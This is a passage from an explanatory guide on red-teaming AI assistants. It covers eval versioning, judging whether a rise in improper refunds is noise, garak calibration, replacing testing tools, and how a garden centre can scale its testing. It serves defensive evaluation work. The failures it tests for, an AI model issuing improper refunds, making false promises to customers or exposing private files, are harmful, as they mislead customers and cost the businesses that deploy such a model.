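Some tools label these changes. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* uses labels such as 3-A, where the number goes up if a change could affect scores and the letter goes up if it affects only how people run the test. Its *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives an example from MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks. An update from 3-A to 4-B extended the time limit to six minutes, so a newer model could score higher just because it had longer to work.

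Inspect Evals suggests two ways to make a fair comparison. The insurer can retest the old assistant with the new tool, or test the new assistant with the old tool. The first is usually better for security because it uses the newer attacks, but it requires a working copy of the old assistant. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the insurer can still score the saved replies with a new evaluator, but it can't find out how the old assistant would have responded to new attacks.

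As a rule of thumb, Inspect Evals treats differences within about two standard errors as noise. Suppose improper refunds rise from 4 in 300 to 8 in 300. The rate has doubled, but the increase of 1.3 percentage points is smaller than two standard errors, which is about 2.3 points. The insurer should run more attempts before blaming the update.

garak's *Calibration* explains that garak also rates a target relative to a group of recent models. These ratings are harder to compare over time because an unchanged assistant can get a different rating when the developers update the group. A target can also rate well while failing many attacks if the other models did just as badly. The insurer therefore bases its limits on its own success rates.

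#### When to replace a tool

The insurer labels 100 of tool B's verdicts by hand every six months, half of them on replies that the tool flagged. It will replace the tool if precision or estimated sensitivity falls below 70%, if the tool can no longer connect to the assistant, or if the tool's attacks stop working while human testers still succeed. A new owner is a reason to review the tool but not necessarily to replace it.

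Before switching, the insurer runs both tools once on the same version of the assistant. Otherwise, it couldn't tell whether the first result from the new tool reflected a change in the assistant.

### What a smaller firm can leave out

A garden centre has a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, prices and plants. It can't take actions, and it reads only the public website. Japan AISI advises fitting the red team to the size and nature of both the organisation and the system, and ETSI lets companies consider cost and risk tolerance when they choose controls.

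The garden centre needs only two test statements, one about false promises and one about a large bill. For the bill, it can set a spending limit with its supplier and check that the limit works. For false promises, the owner and an employee write 30 questions in which a customer tries to get a discount or a guarantee, then read the answers themselves. They can also run a free scan with garak, like the one Aracan describes for an internal chatbot. The whole test takes about a day.

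If the model answers thirty questions without making a false promise, the garden centre can rule out only failure rates above about 10%. That evidence would be far too weak for the insurer, which has medical records to protect, but the garden centre risks little more than a dispute over a price. It should save the questions and ask them again whenever the model, the instructions or the website's prices change.

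The garden centre doesn't need AgentDojo, a file-access test or an outside tester because its chatbot has no tools or private data. Its size alone wouldn't justify leaving them out. A two-person medical practice whose assistant reads patients' files has much the same risk of disclosure as the insurer. It should restrict the assistant's file access before paying for a scanner. If the garden centre later lets its chatbot look up customers' orders, it will need a file-access test too.
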